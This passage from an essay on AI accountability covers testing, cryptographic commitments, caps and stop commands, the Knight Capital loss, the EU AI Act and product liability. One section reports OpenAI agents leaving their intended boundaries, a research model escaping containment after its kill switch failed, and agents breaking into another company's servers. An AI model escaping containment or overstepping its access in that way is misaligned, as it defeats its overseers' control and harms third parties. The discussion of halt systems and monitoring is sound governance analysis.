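The shop therefore has good evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, and it can get this evidence without knowing how the agent works internally. But the evidence applies only to claims like those in the test. If all 300 orders came from the second half of a month, the test would not reveal that the agent reads dates month first.

Lithium remains the same substance from one year to the next, whereas a vendor can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) points out that engineers regularly change search rankings and spam filters, and that some learning systems update themselves after every decision. A trial of such a system may be out of date before anyone reads the results. Medicine also relies on more than trials. When patients fall ill after taking a drug that has passed its trials, doctors and regulators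 try to find out whether the drug was responsible and who else is at risk, even if nobody knows how it works.

Some writers defend explanations in medicine more directly. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge that sacrificing accuracy for interpretability may be a "lethal prejudice". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a system's reasoning can still improve clinicians' working understanding of the system, make their AI-assisted decisions more accurate, and help them justify those decisions. Experiments can settle whether such explanations improve accuracy.

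Careful testing can still give a person much of the understanding that the tracing condition requires. But the tests must match how the system is actually used, and the person needs a way to notice when the system or its use has changed. Both are easier to achieve for software that reads one kind of scan than for an agent that does whatever its users ask.

### Committing to a rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, worry that people may distrust a decision even when the rule behind it is explained. For example, a taxpayer may suspect that an official singled her out even if the government agency publishes its rule for choosing whom to audit. Publishing everything could also expose private data and help tax cheats avoid detection. Kroll and colleagues instead want the agency to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that it decided every case under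 rules it had announced and applied consistently.

Their main tool is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A program turns a file into a short string of characters and produces an opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the string, or feasibly find a different file and key that match it. An agency can therefore publish the string, keep the file secret, and later prove that it has not changed the file.

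Suppose a tax authority has a secret rule, *f*, for choosing whom to audit. It would proceed as follows:

1. Before any tax returns arrive, it publishes A, a commitment to the code for *f*.
2. When a taxpayer files a return, *x*, it publishes B, a commitment to *x*.
3. It runs the code on the return to get a decision, *y*, and publishes C, a commitment to *y*.
4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. This is a proof that anyone can check against A, B and C without learning the rule, the return or the decision.
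5. If the taxpayer objects, a court can order the authority to hand over the rule, the return, the decision and the opening keys, and can check that they match what it published.

Because A comes first, the authority cannot write a rule to catch a critic after seeing her return. Anyone can confirm that A is the same in every case. A proof can also show that the rule has certain properties, for example that a lender's software would have given an applicant the same credit score if her gender had been different.

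Decisions that involve chance need an extra step. The US State Department runs a lottery for 50,000 permanent residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect that it favours people the government likes, and winners may face reprisals from others who think they secretly helped the United States. Software errors also led the department to announce incorrect results for the 2012 lottery. Publishing the code would not settle the suspicions, because the software draws new random numbers each time it runs and nobody can repeat the draw. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department generate all the random numbers from one starting value, or seed. It could make the seed by combining a number from a public draw with a number it had committed to earlier and something unique to each application. Anyone with the seed and the inputs could then repeat the lottery. Proving that the department had not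 added extra applications for people of its choice would still be harder.

These proofs provide one kind of accountability without any explanation. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018), which analyses this protocol among others, counts a protocol as accountable if it can identify every party whose departure from the protocol caused a security violation. By that definition, an authority that faithfully applies a foolish rule has done nothing wrong. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. If the shop had committed to its agent's software, the woman with the kettle could have received a valid proof that the shop treated her exactly as it treated everyone else, even though the agent had misread her date.

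Such proofs also have practical limits. People have to design a system for them from the start and record everything that affects its output, including any random choices. One system, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lets auditors put questions to a model's owner without knowing any cryptography, but its developers had not yet extended it beyond logistic regression, a statistical method far simpler than the models behind AI agents.

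In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll, first author of the 2017 paper, argues that policy should make known the assumptions and choices behind a system, and the grounds on which someone judged it adequate, rather than demand an explanation for its every behaviour. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it adequate, however mysterious its workings, and Kroll calls it malpractice to use technology that is not up to the task.

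Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes accountability as a relationship in which one party answers to another. This relationship requires records of how people built and ran the system, and an explanation alone does not create it. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Its software had tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it, and the backup failed in the same way. The inquiry explained this in detail, but nobody held any individual or part of the development team directly responsible, although the European Space Agency was still responsible as an organisation. Programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have exposed the fault, but each had concentrated on their own part of the work.

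In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll asks for more than the commitments can supply. Kroll argues that people should be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. For the tax authority, this would mean showing who chose the audit rule and what they hoped to achieve with it, as well as proving that officials applied it. Kroll also identifies gaps between these requirements and the tools that practitioners have. This position is compatible with the 2017 paper, which never claimed that procedure was enough, but together the two papers make it hard to cite Kroll as someone who thinks accountability needs no explanation.

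A full record might not be enough either. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) notes that, under one technical definition of traceability, each element of a software product should already establish "its reason for existing". But the record doesn't determine whether that reason was a good one, so someone has to read it and judge.

### The double standard

People are often poor at explaining their own decisions, yet we trust them with authority and hold them responsible for what they do. If that is acceptable, demanding a full explanation from a machine looks like a double standard.

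*I, Black Box* (Kovite 2019), a military lawyer's essay on AI in war, collects some of the psychological evidence. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. None of them mentioned the word pair when they explained their choice. They gave reasons such as liking the box or having mothers who used Tide. In another experiment, people looked at photographs of two women and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then sometimes gave them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed the switch only 25 percent of the time. When they didn't notice, they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made, such as the woman's earrings.

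Kovite adds, however, that people do identify what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and they find it plausible that it would affect them. That probably covers many of the decisions others ask them to explain, such as refusing a loan because the applicant is deeply in debt.

Kovite also doesn't conclude that machines can do without explanation. She hopes explainable AI will be easier to correct than people are. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a nearby building held by the Taliban, and killed about 40 civilians. Before the attack, a member of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person on the ground replied, in effect, that the people there were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. This was circular, because it assumed they had the right compound, which was in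 doubt. The exchange did not prevent the attack, but the reply gave the crew a reason they could have challenged, which a bare instruction to fire would not have done.

There are good reasons to treat machines differently from people in some respects. A person who gives a reason also accepts a standard to which others can hold her. If a clerk says she refused a refund because the box was open, the next customer with an open box can expect the same treatment, even if the clerk had a different motive the first time. A machine's stated reason binds nobody unless some person or organisation stands behind it. Finding the cause of a fault is also worth more effort in a machine, because a clerk who misreads dates wrongs only her own customers, while a model with the same fault may repeat it in every shop that uses it. Finally, engineers design AI systems, unlike the clerk's brain, and Kroll argues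 that the opacity of these systems is often a choice, in which case it is fair to ask why the engineers did not choose otherwise.

The charge of a double standard is therefore a good objection to banning every system whose inner workings nobody can fully describe, since no human official could pass that test. It does not excuse a lender from giving reasons for refusing a loan, because we already expect those from human lenders. A fault in widely used software may also still deserve a more thorough investigation than one clerk's mistake.

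### Five purposes of human control

People disagree partly because they want human control for different purposes. At least five are common, and they require different amounts of explanation.

| Purpose of human control | Does it need an explanation? |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision: a human prevents errors | Often only an account of how the system tends to fail, so that people know when not to trust it |
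| Responsibility and accountability: someone answers for the result | Yes, in part: accountability may require knowing why the system chose A over B, and a responsible person needs enough information to rely on it with good reason |
| Morality and dignity: a human makes decisions such as whether to kill | Not for dignity itself, which requires a human to make the final decision, though she may need reasons to decide well |
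| Democratic engagement and consent: people affected by a system can accept or contest its use | Yes, in terms that those people can understand |
| Institutional stability: a visible human presence maintains public trust | No |

These purposes can conflict. A ship may have to shoot down an incoming missile faster than any human can react, so requiring a person's approval may make the ship less safe. Someone who thinks that only a human should decide to kill might still want a person to approve any attack on people. Public trust needs only the appearance of control. For example, a back-up driver in a self-driving car might reassure pedestrians without making the car safer. That reassurance may be worth having, but it doesn't put anyone in a position to be responsible for what the car does.

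The purpose also determines who should receive an explanation. Robbins says that an explanation meant for control should go to the person using the system. A doctor may be able to judge a heat map that shows which parts of a brain scan led to a diagnosis, while the patient probably can't. But if the purpose is to let the patient consent or object, an explanation that only her doctor understands is not much use to her.

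Responsibility is the most disputed of the five. The law can sometimes make an organisation pay without finding anyone at fault or explaining the system. Moral responsibility is harder to separate from reasons. On a strict view, a person who decides with an AI's advice is responsible for the decision only if she can judge the reasons for and against it. A bare recommendation doesn't let her do that, so she needs the system's reasons.

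The case of Herbert, the executive who rejected April on the advice of biased software, shows why this is attractive. Suppose he had thought April was an excellent candidate before he saw the recommendation. Without the software's reasons, he can't tell whether the recommendation reflects something he missed or a mistake. He can follow it and act against his own judgement for reasons he doesn't know, or he can ignore the software whenever he disagrees, in which case there is little point in having it.

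One reply is that people often rely on experts responsibly without knowing their reasons, as a pilot relies on mechanics. Herbert could do the same if he knew the software's record. Suppose an auditor examined 200 cases in which he and the software had disagreed, and found that the software was right in 150. Herbert would then have a good reason to defer to it, and could be responsible for doing so. But suppose 12 of the 200 candidates were Black women, and the software was wrong about 10 of them. The overall figure would be the same, but it would mislead him about April. He could avoid this error by asking for figures for each group, if he thought to ask. A stated reason might have exposed the bias from April's case alone, provided the software had actually relied on that reason.

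## What limits on inputs, budgets and access can guarantee

A test such as the one on 300 refund claims estimates how often a system goes wrong. A limit can cap the damage regardless of how often or why the system fails. For example, a $5,000 daily limit on an agent's payouts holds even if nobody can predict what the agent will do next. But every limit rests on assumptions, mostly about the agent's surroundings.

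### Kinds of limit

A filter on inputs restricts what a system receives. If a shop strips card numbers out of customers' messages before its AI agent reads them, the agent can't repeat those numbers to anyone. The shop has to assume that the filter recognises every card number and that nothing else in the messages needs removing. But a customer might explain that she is returning a blood pressure monitor because her husband has died, and the filter would pass those private details on to the agent.

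Spending caps and rate caps limit totals, such as dollars a day, messages an hour or minutes of running time. Their guarantees are simple arithmetic, but they limit harm only if the thing counted is a fair measure of it. A cap of 100 e-mails a day suits advertising, where one more e-mail is a small nuisance, but it does little to protect confidential files, because a single e-mail may do all the harm. A spending cap also has to count money as soon as the agent commits it, or payments already promised may go through after the agent reaches the cap.

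Permissions determine which data an agent can read and which tools it can use. An agent that can't open payroll records can't disclose them, however it behaves. But the shop needs an accurate list of what each permission allows. A tool meant to update an order might also change the delivery address. An agent that can both read customer records and send e-mail can also do harm that neither permission would allow alone.

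Requiring a person to approve certain actions guarantees only that none of them happens without someone's consent. How much this is worth depends on what else the person can do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to make this precise. They treat the human as an "oracle" that the machine consults, and count a question to the human as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, where halting the machine doesn't count as an output.

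By this definition, a clerk who can only approve or block the agent's refusals never answers a real question, because the choice is between the agent's response and no response. If the agent wrongly refuses the woman with the kettle her $40, blocking the refusal still doesn't get her the money. The clerk would answer a real question if they could replace the refusal with a refund.

The form of the question also matters. A clerk can answer 20 yes-or-no questions in turn but could not choose among all 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible sets of answers, even though the two tasks are equivalent in theory. Chiodo and colleagues also point out that involving people more deeply has a drawback, because the more often their answers steer the process, the harder it is to predict where it will end.

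Besides the ability to spot errors, a person approving a system's actions needs enough information, time and authority. The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows what can happen otherwise. The cathedral's alarm system, which did not use AI, detected the fire but could not call the fire brigade itself, because French rules reserve that step for a person to avoid false call-outs. The employee on duty, who was working unsupervised on his third day in the job, could not tell from the alarm exactly where the fire was. He sent a guard to look, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager, who didn't pick up. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the alarm.

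A stop command limits how long a fault continues after someone decides to end it. It helps only if somebody notices the fault, the command works, and stopping is safer than carrying on. Stopping is usually safe for an AI agent that handles refunds, because customers can wait for a clerk, but it may not be for software that is flying an aircraft. A stop command also doesn't undo what the system has already done.

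### A worst case for refunds

Suppose a large retailer's refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day and may pay at most $50 on each. The most it can lose in a day is $100,000, so a fault that goes unnoticed for three days could cost $300,000. The retailer then caps the agent's total refunds at $5,000 a day. If the agent handles *n* requests a day and may pay up to *p* on each, the daily cap is *C*, and someone stops the agent after *d* days, then the most it can pay out is

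min(*n* × *p*, *C*) × *d* = min($100,000, $5,000) × 3 = $15,000.

This calculation does not require explaining the agent's behavior. The bound holds even if the agent misreads dates or acts on a customer's lie, and even if the vendor replaces the model overnight.

The retailer chooses *p* and *C*, but it can only estimate *d*. Customers who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain, so the retailer might not discover the fault for a month, which would raise the worst case to $150,000. It could make the three-day estimate more reliable by comparing refunds with returned goods every third day. This requires records of both, so the bound depends partly on whether the retailer can reconstruct what the agent did.

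Setting the cap also requires forecasting demand. A budget of $5,000 covers only 100 refunds of $50. If a faulty batch of kettles leads to 300 valid claims of $50 in one day, the agent must delay or refuse 200 of them, so the limit itself harms customers.

The $15,000 worst case also covers only one incident. If the retailer restarts the agent without knowing what went wrong, the fault may recur, and a fault that recurred every month could cost $180,000 a year. The retailer could avoid losing that much without finding the cause, by lowering the cap or going back to clerks. But finding the cause may be the cheapest way to keep the agent working as before.

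### Harms that the cap doesn't count

Wrongful refusals, like the refusal of the kettle refund, never count towards a spending cap. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 1 percent of its 2,000 daily requests, or 20 customers a day. If each was owed $40, after three days the retailer has kept $2,400 of its customers' money and recorded it as a saving.

False statements can also create costs that the cap doesn't limit. Air Canada's chatbot paid nothing to the bereaved passenger it misinformed, but the airline later had to pay him $650.88. Similarly, the retailer's agent could wrongly tell 2,000 customers in a day that they have 90 days to return their purchases. None of these promises would count towards the cap, but the retailer might later have to honour many of them.

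Permissions limit how much data the agent can leak. If it can open only the order under discussion, 2,000 requests a day can expose at most 2,000 orders. But there is no obvious way to convert that number into an amount of harm. Most people wouldn't mind much if a stranger learned that they had bought a kettle, but a leaked delivery address could endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent partner.

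The retailer can add a limit for each of these harms, for example by having the agent quote its returns policy from a fixed text, but it will do so only for harms it has thought of. A limit is therefore only as good as the retailer's prediction of what the system can reach and which harms matter. That is often easier to predict than how the agent will behave, because the retailer can assume the agent will do the worst thing within its reach and only has to work out what that is.

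The same point affects responsibility. A manager who approves the cap and the three-day check knowingly accepts a possible loss of $15,000, and it is fair to hold her responsible if that loss happens. If the wrongful refusals never occurred to her, she did not knowingly accept them, and she may be to blame for them only if she should have thought of them.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, had many limits when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the cause, a fault in ordinary trading software. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

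The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had counted the shares traded, so that the software would stop once it had filled the original order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When 212 customer orders carrying that signal reached the missed server, Power Peg started again and, without its counter, kept sending orders.

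In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

One of Knight's limits kept the price of each order within 9.5 percent of the market price, but the problem was the number of orders. That limit also didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Another limit, of $2 million, applied to the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so they had to know the limits themselves.

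An automatic stop at $2 million would have prevented nearly all of the loss, without anyone needing to know about Power Peg or the eighth server. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, growing by more than $2 million a second on average. Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of their value, which on $2 million would be $140,000. The loss with a stop might have been somewhat higher, because some orders would already have been on their way to the exchanges.

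Knight made things worse by trying to find the cause while the software kept trading. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg then started up on those servers too. Staff had been sent a correct clue before the market opened, in 97 automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In an emergency like this one, it is better to stop the system first and look for the cause afterwards.

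The law already required the kind of limit that Knight lacked. The SEC's 2010 market-access rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take them past pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also catch orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition, whatever caused the error. Brokers must also describe their controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

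Knight's first review of its controls mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither that review nor the later ones considered what would happen if the order software itself malfunctioned. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies, but it failed to predict that it would need one here.

An earlier failure could have prompted that prediction. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight identified the error and took several steps to prevent a repeat, including adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight had not adequately considered the root causes of such incidents or why its controls had failed to limit the harm. Knight could explain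 the 2011 loss, but the explanation was of little help in 2012. Knight would have learned more by asking why nothing had stopped the losses sooner, a question it could have answered without knowing about the test data.

Knight's trades also harmed other investors. In 37 stocks, the firm's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent, and some investors got worse prices as a result. A threshold based on a broker's capital doesn't directly measure this harm, so a much larger firm could disrupt the same stocks while staying within its own threshold.

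### OpenAI's halt system and safety cases

OpenAI now combines both kinds of control. It published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. Four months earlier, its agents had moved beyond their intended boundaries despite existing controls, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company trains its models in isolated computing environments without live internet access. It tests the isolation by having teams of its own models try to break it, and does not claim that it is unbreachable. These tests give good evidence about the kinds of attempt those models made, but less about what a more capable model might try.

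OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop command for the company's research systems that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If the stop system goes down, the models' output stops too. At Knight, by contrast, orders kept going out unless someone intervened.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to intervene. On 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and it took another two and a half hours for someone to end the run by hand. If a 35-second halt had immediately followed the acknowledgement, the incident would have lasted less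 than 19 minutes, nearly all of it before anyone decided to act.

Even a short delay limits the harm only if something else restricts what the system can do in that time. The retailer can lose at most $5,000 for each day of delay, but there is no comparable figure for a capable model with internet access.

OpenAI uses safety cases to address this problem by prediction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of the most advanced models that uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Full safety cases are still an aspiration. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in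 new ways as they become more capable.

A halt system can work without anyone knowing why a model misbehaves, but a safety case must give reasons to think the risk is acceptable. Those reasons might include an explanation of the model's behaviour or rest on tests and containment alone. They matter more as OpenAI relaxes its limits. EconoTimes reports that before employees use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use it with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI has then lifted one of its main limits based on a prediction about the model, and it relies on monitoring to catch cases where the prediction is wrong.

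The guidelines for safety cases also cover incident investigations. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and fixed the security gap. The gap was a configuration error, which engineers could correct without explaining why the model had exploited it.

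## What the law requires, and where it assigns responsibility without an explanation

A company that has closed a security gap may see no need to find out why its model exploited it, and the law does not always require it to. A law may require records and competent overseers, reasons for the person affected by a decision, or only compensation for the victim. The European Union has legislated for all of these, so its rules help show when responsibility depends on an explanation.

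### Records and overseers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services like credit. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, so this part of the law does little for the woman with the kettle. Annex III does cover software that filters job applicants, like the system Herbert trusted.

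Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it. The fuller text published by the law firm activeMind.legal adds a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. These requirements come close to the first half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Like that half, they don't require the overseer to know why the system produced a particular output. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account where available.

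Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act focuses on providers (the firms that develop a system) and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer that gives a recruiter 30 seconds per applicant may cause automation bias even if the provider has warned her about it clearly.

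The organisations that use a system, which the Act calls deployers, have their own duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The provider's duty to keep logs has the same qualification, according to the copy of the Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If an applicant challenges her rejection after eight months, the employer may already have deleted the log, perhaps lawfully.

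Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a man with a heart attack a low priority, and he dies. If the ambulance service learns of this on 1 March, the software's provider must report it as soon as anyone there suspects that the software was a cause, and within 10 days at the latest, by 11 March. The limit is 15 days for most other incidents, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

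The provider therefore has to report before it can explain anything, and then has to look for an explanation, but it doesn't have to find one. A provider that investigated properly and never discovered why the software ranked the call so low would seem to have complied if it assessed the risk and took a suitable precaution, such as sending every call about chest pain to a human dispatcher.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report incidents. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack when OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's servers.

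### A delayed start

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules on classification, oversight, logs and deployers will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

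The omnibus did not postpone the duty to report serious incidents or the Act's right to an explanation. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. It is unclear how much either provision achieves before the postponed rules take effect, because both concern only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new start dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts nearly every system in use today, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030. Regulators may read the exemption more narrowly, but they have been slow to offer guidance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission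 had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by the summer of 2026, and several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that would receive the reports.

### What a person may ask about a decision

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a system listed in Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". April, the candidate Herbert rejected, could learn that software had recommended rejecting her and that Herbert had followed its advice. The wording leaves open whether he would also have to find out why the software had marked her down. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues for a broad reading in *Consumers right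 to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations to cover the data used and how the system reached the specific outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one for significant decisions that are fully automated, by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The legal scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that this did not give people a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) and recognised "a genuine right to an explanation".

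A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

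An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to CK's data, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The agency must do this even if the process is complex. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score she received, it must explain the difference too. It need not disclose the whole algorithm. Sending her only a complex formula, or a detailed description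 of every step, would not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The judges also suggested that it might be enough for an explanation to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Suppose she scored 48 and needed 50. The agency could rerun the assessment with one item changed and tell her that three years at her current address instead of one would have raised her score to 53. Nobody would have to understand the model's internal computations to do this.

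Such an answer doesn't show, however, that length of residence is a good reason to refuse someone a phone contract. Several changes might each have altered the result, and an agency that chose which one to mention could report the address and leave out her age.

The Vienna court had worried about this sort of selective or false account, and thought the right would be "meaningless and useless" if CK couldn't check what the agency told her. The Court of Justice did not give her the other customers' scores. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake. This makes checking possible, but it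 depends on an authority having the time and skill to do it.

The words "actually applied" matter for AI agents because an agent's stated reasons may have played no part in its decision. The shop probably could not meet the standard just by asking its agent why it had refused the refund. It is doubtful whether the GDPR would treat wrongly refusing a $40 refund as significant in the first place, although CK's case involved only €10 a month.

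### Paying for harm that nobody can explain

Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain harms even if it was not at fault. Courts have also long been willing to infer fault without a full explanation. In 1863 English judges heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window. He couldn't show why it fell. The judges held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, and left it to the warehouse's owner to prove otherwise.

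The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, combines strict liability with presumptions like this one. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The victim must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

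Suppose Marta buys a controller for her hot-water tank in March 2027. A learned model in the controller decides when to heat the water, and the manufacturer updates it over the internet. One night the tank boils and bursts, causing €18,000 of damage to her flat. Marta had set the temperature to 55 degrees and has no idea what went wrong. Her claim could proceed as follows:

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a plumber's report and a picture of the setting in her app.
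2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as temperature logs, test results and records of updates. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the controller was defective.
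4. If the manufacturer does disclose it, Marta can still obtain the same presumption in two ways. She can show that the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Boiling water that should have been at 55 degrees looks like an obvious malfunction.
5. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the flood, because a burst tank is typical of what happens when a controller overheats water.

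The manufacturer may rebut each presumption, for example by showing that a faulty safety valve burst the tank at a normal temperature.

A less obvious failure would be harder for Marta to prove. Suppose the tank was old, and the logs show only that the controller ran the heater for 40 minutes longer than usual. The plumber thinks the controller was probably to blame, but proving it would require explaining how the model came to keep the heater on. The directive also requires the court to presume a defect and its link to the damage if Marta shows that both are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The directive's preamble lists the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such complexity.

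So if nobody can explain the failure, the manufacturer may well have to pay. This gives it a reason to keep good records, which it may need to rebut a presumption. But the incentive is incomplete, because a manufacturer has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If it never recorded temperatures, it can't be accused of withholding them, and Marta would have to rely on the other presumptions.

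Marta also doesn't have to find out which company's work failed. If the manufacturer bought the model from a supplier and the model was defective, both are liable, and she can claim the full amount from either. The two companies can work out later how to share it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer. None of these companies can limit its liability to her by contract.

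The manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not when the cause is software, or an update, that remains within its control. In countries that allow it, the manufacturer can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have explained it. If running the controller for a week on an old tank would have revealed the overheating, the manufacturer can't use this defence just because its engineers couldn't explain why the model caused it. The defence is stronger when the failure depends on circumstances that no reasonable series of tests would have included.

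The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. So it would not help the woman with the kettle, who lost only a refund, or CK and April, who complained about how their cases were decided. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in some claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People with such claims mostly have to rely on national law, or on a tribunal as willing to infer carelessness as the one that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake.

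### The duty and the evidence

The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so, as Piernot and Jankov point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026). A lender may configure software from one company, which uses a second company's model running on a third company's servers. Firms that connect such services often log the AI service's inputs and outputs but not the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved, or the thresholds that turned its output into a decision. The developer may also have replaced the model since the lender tested it. Without records of versions and changes, it can be impossible to establish which configuration led to a particular applicant's refusal.

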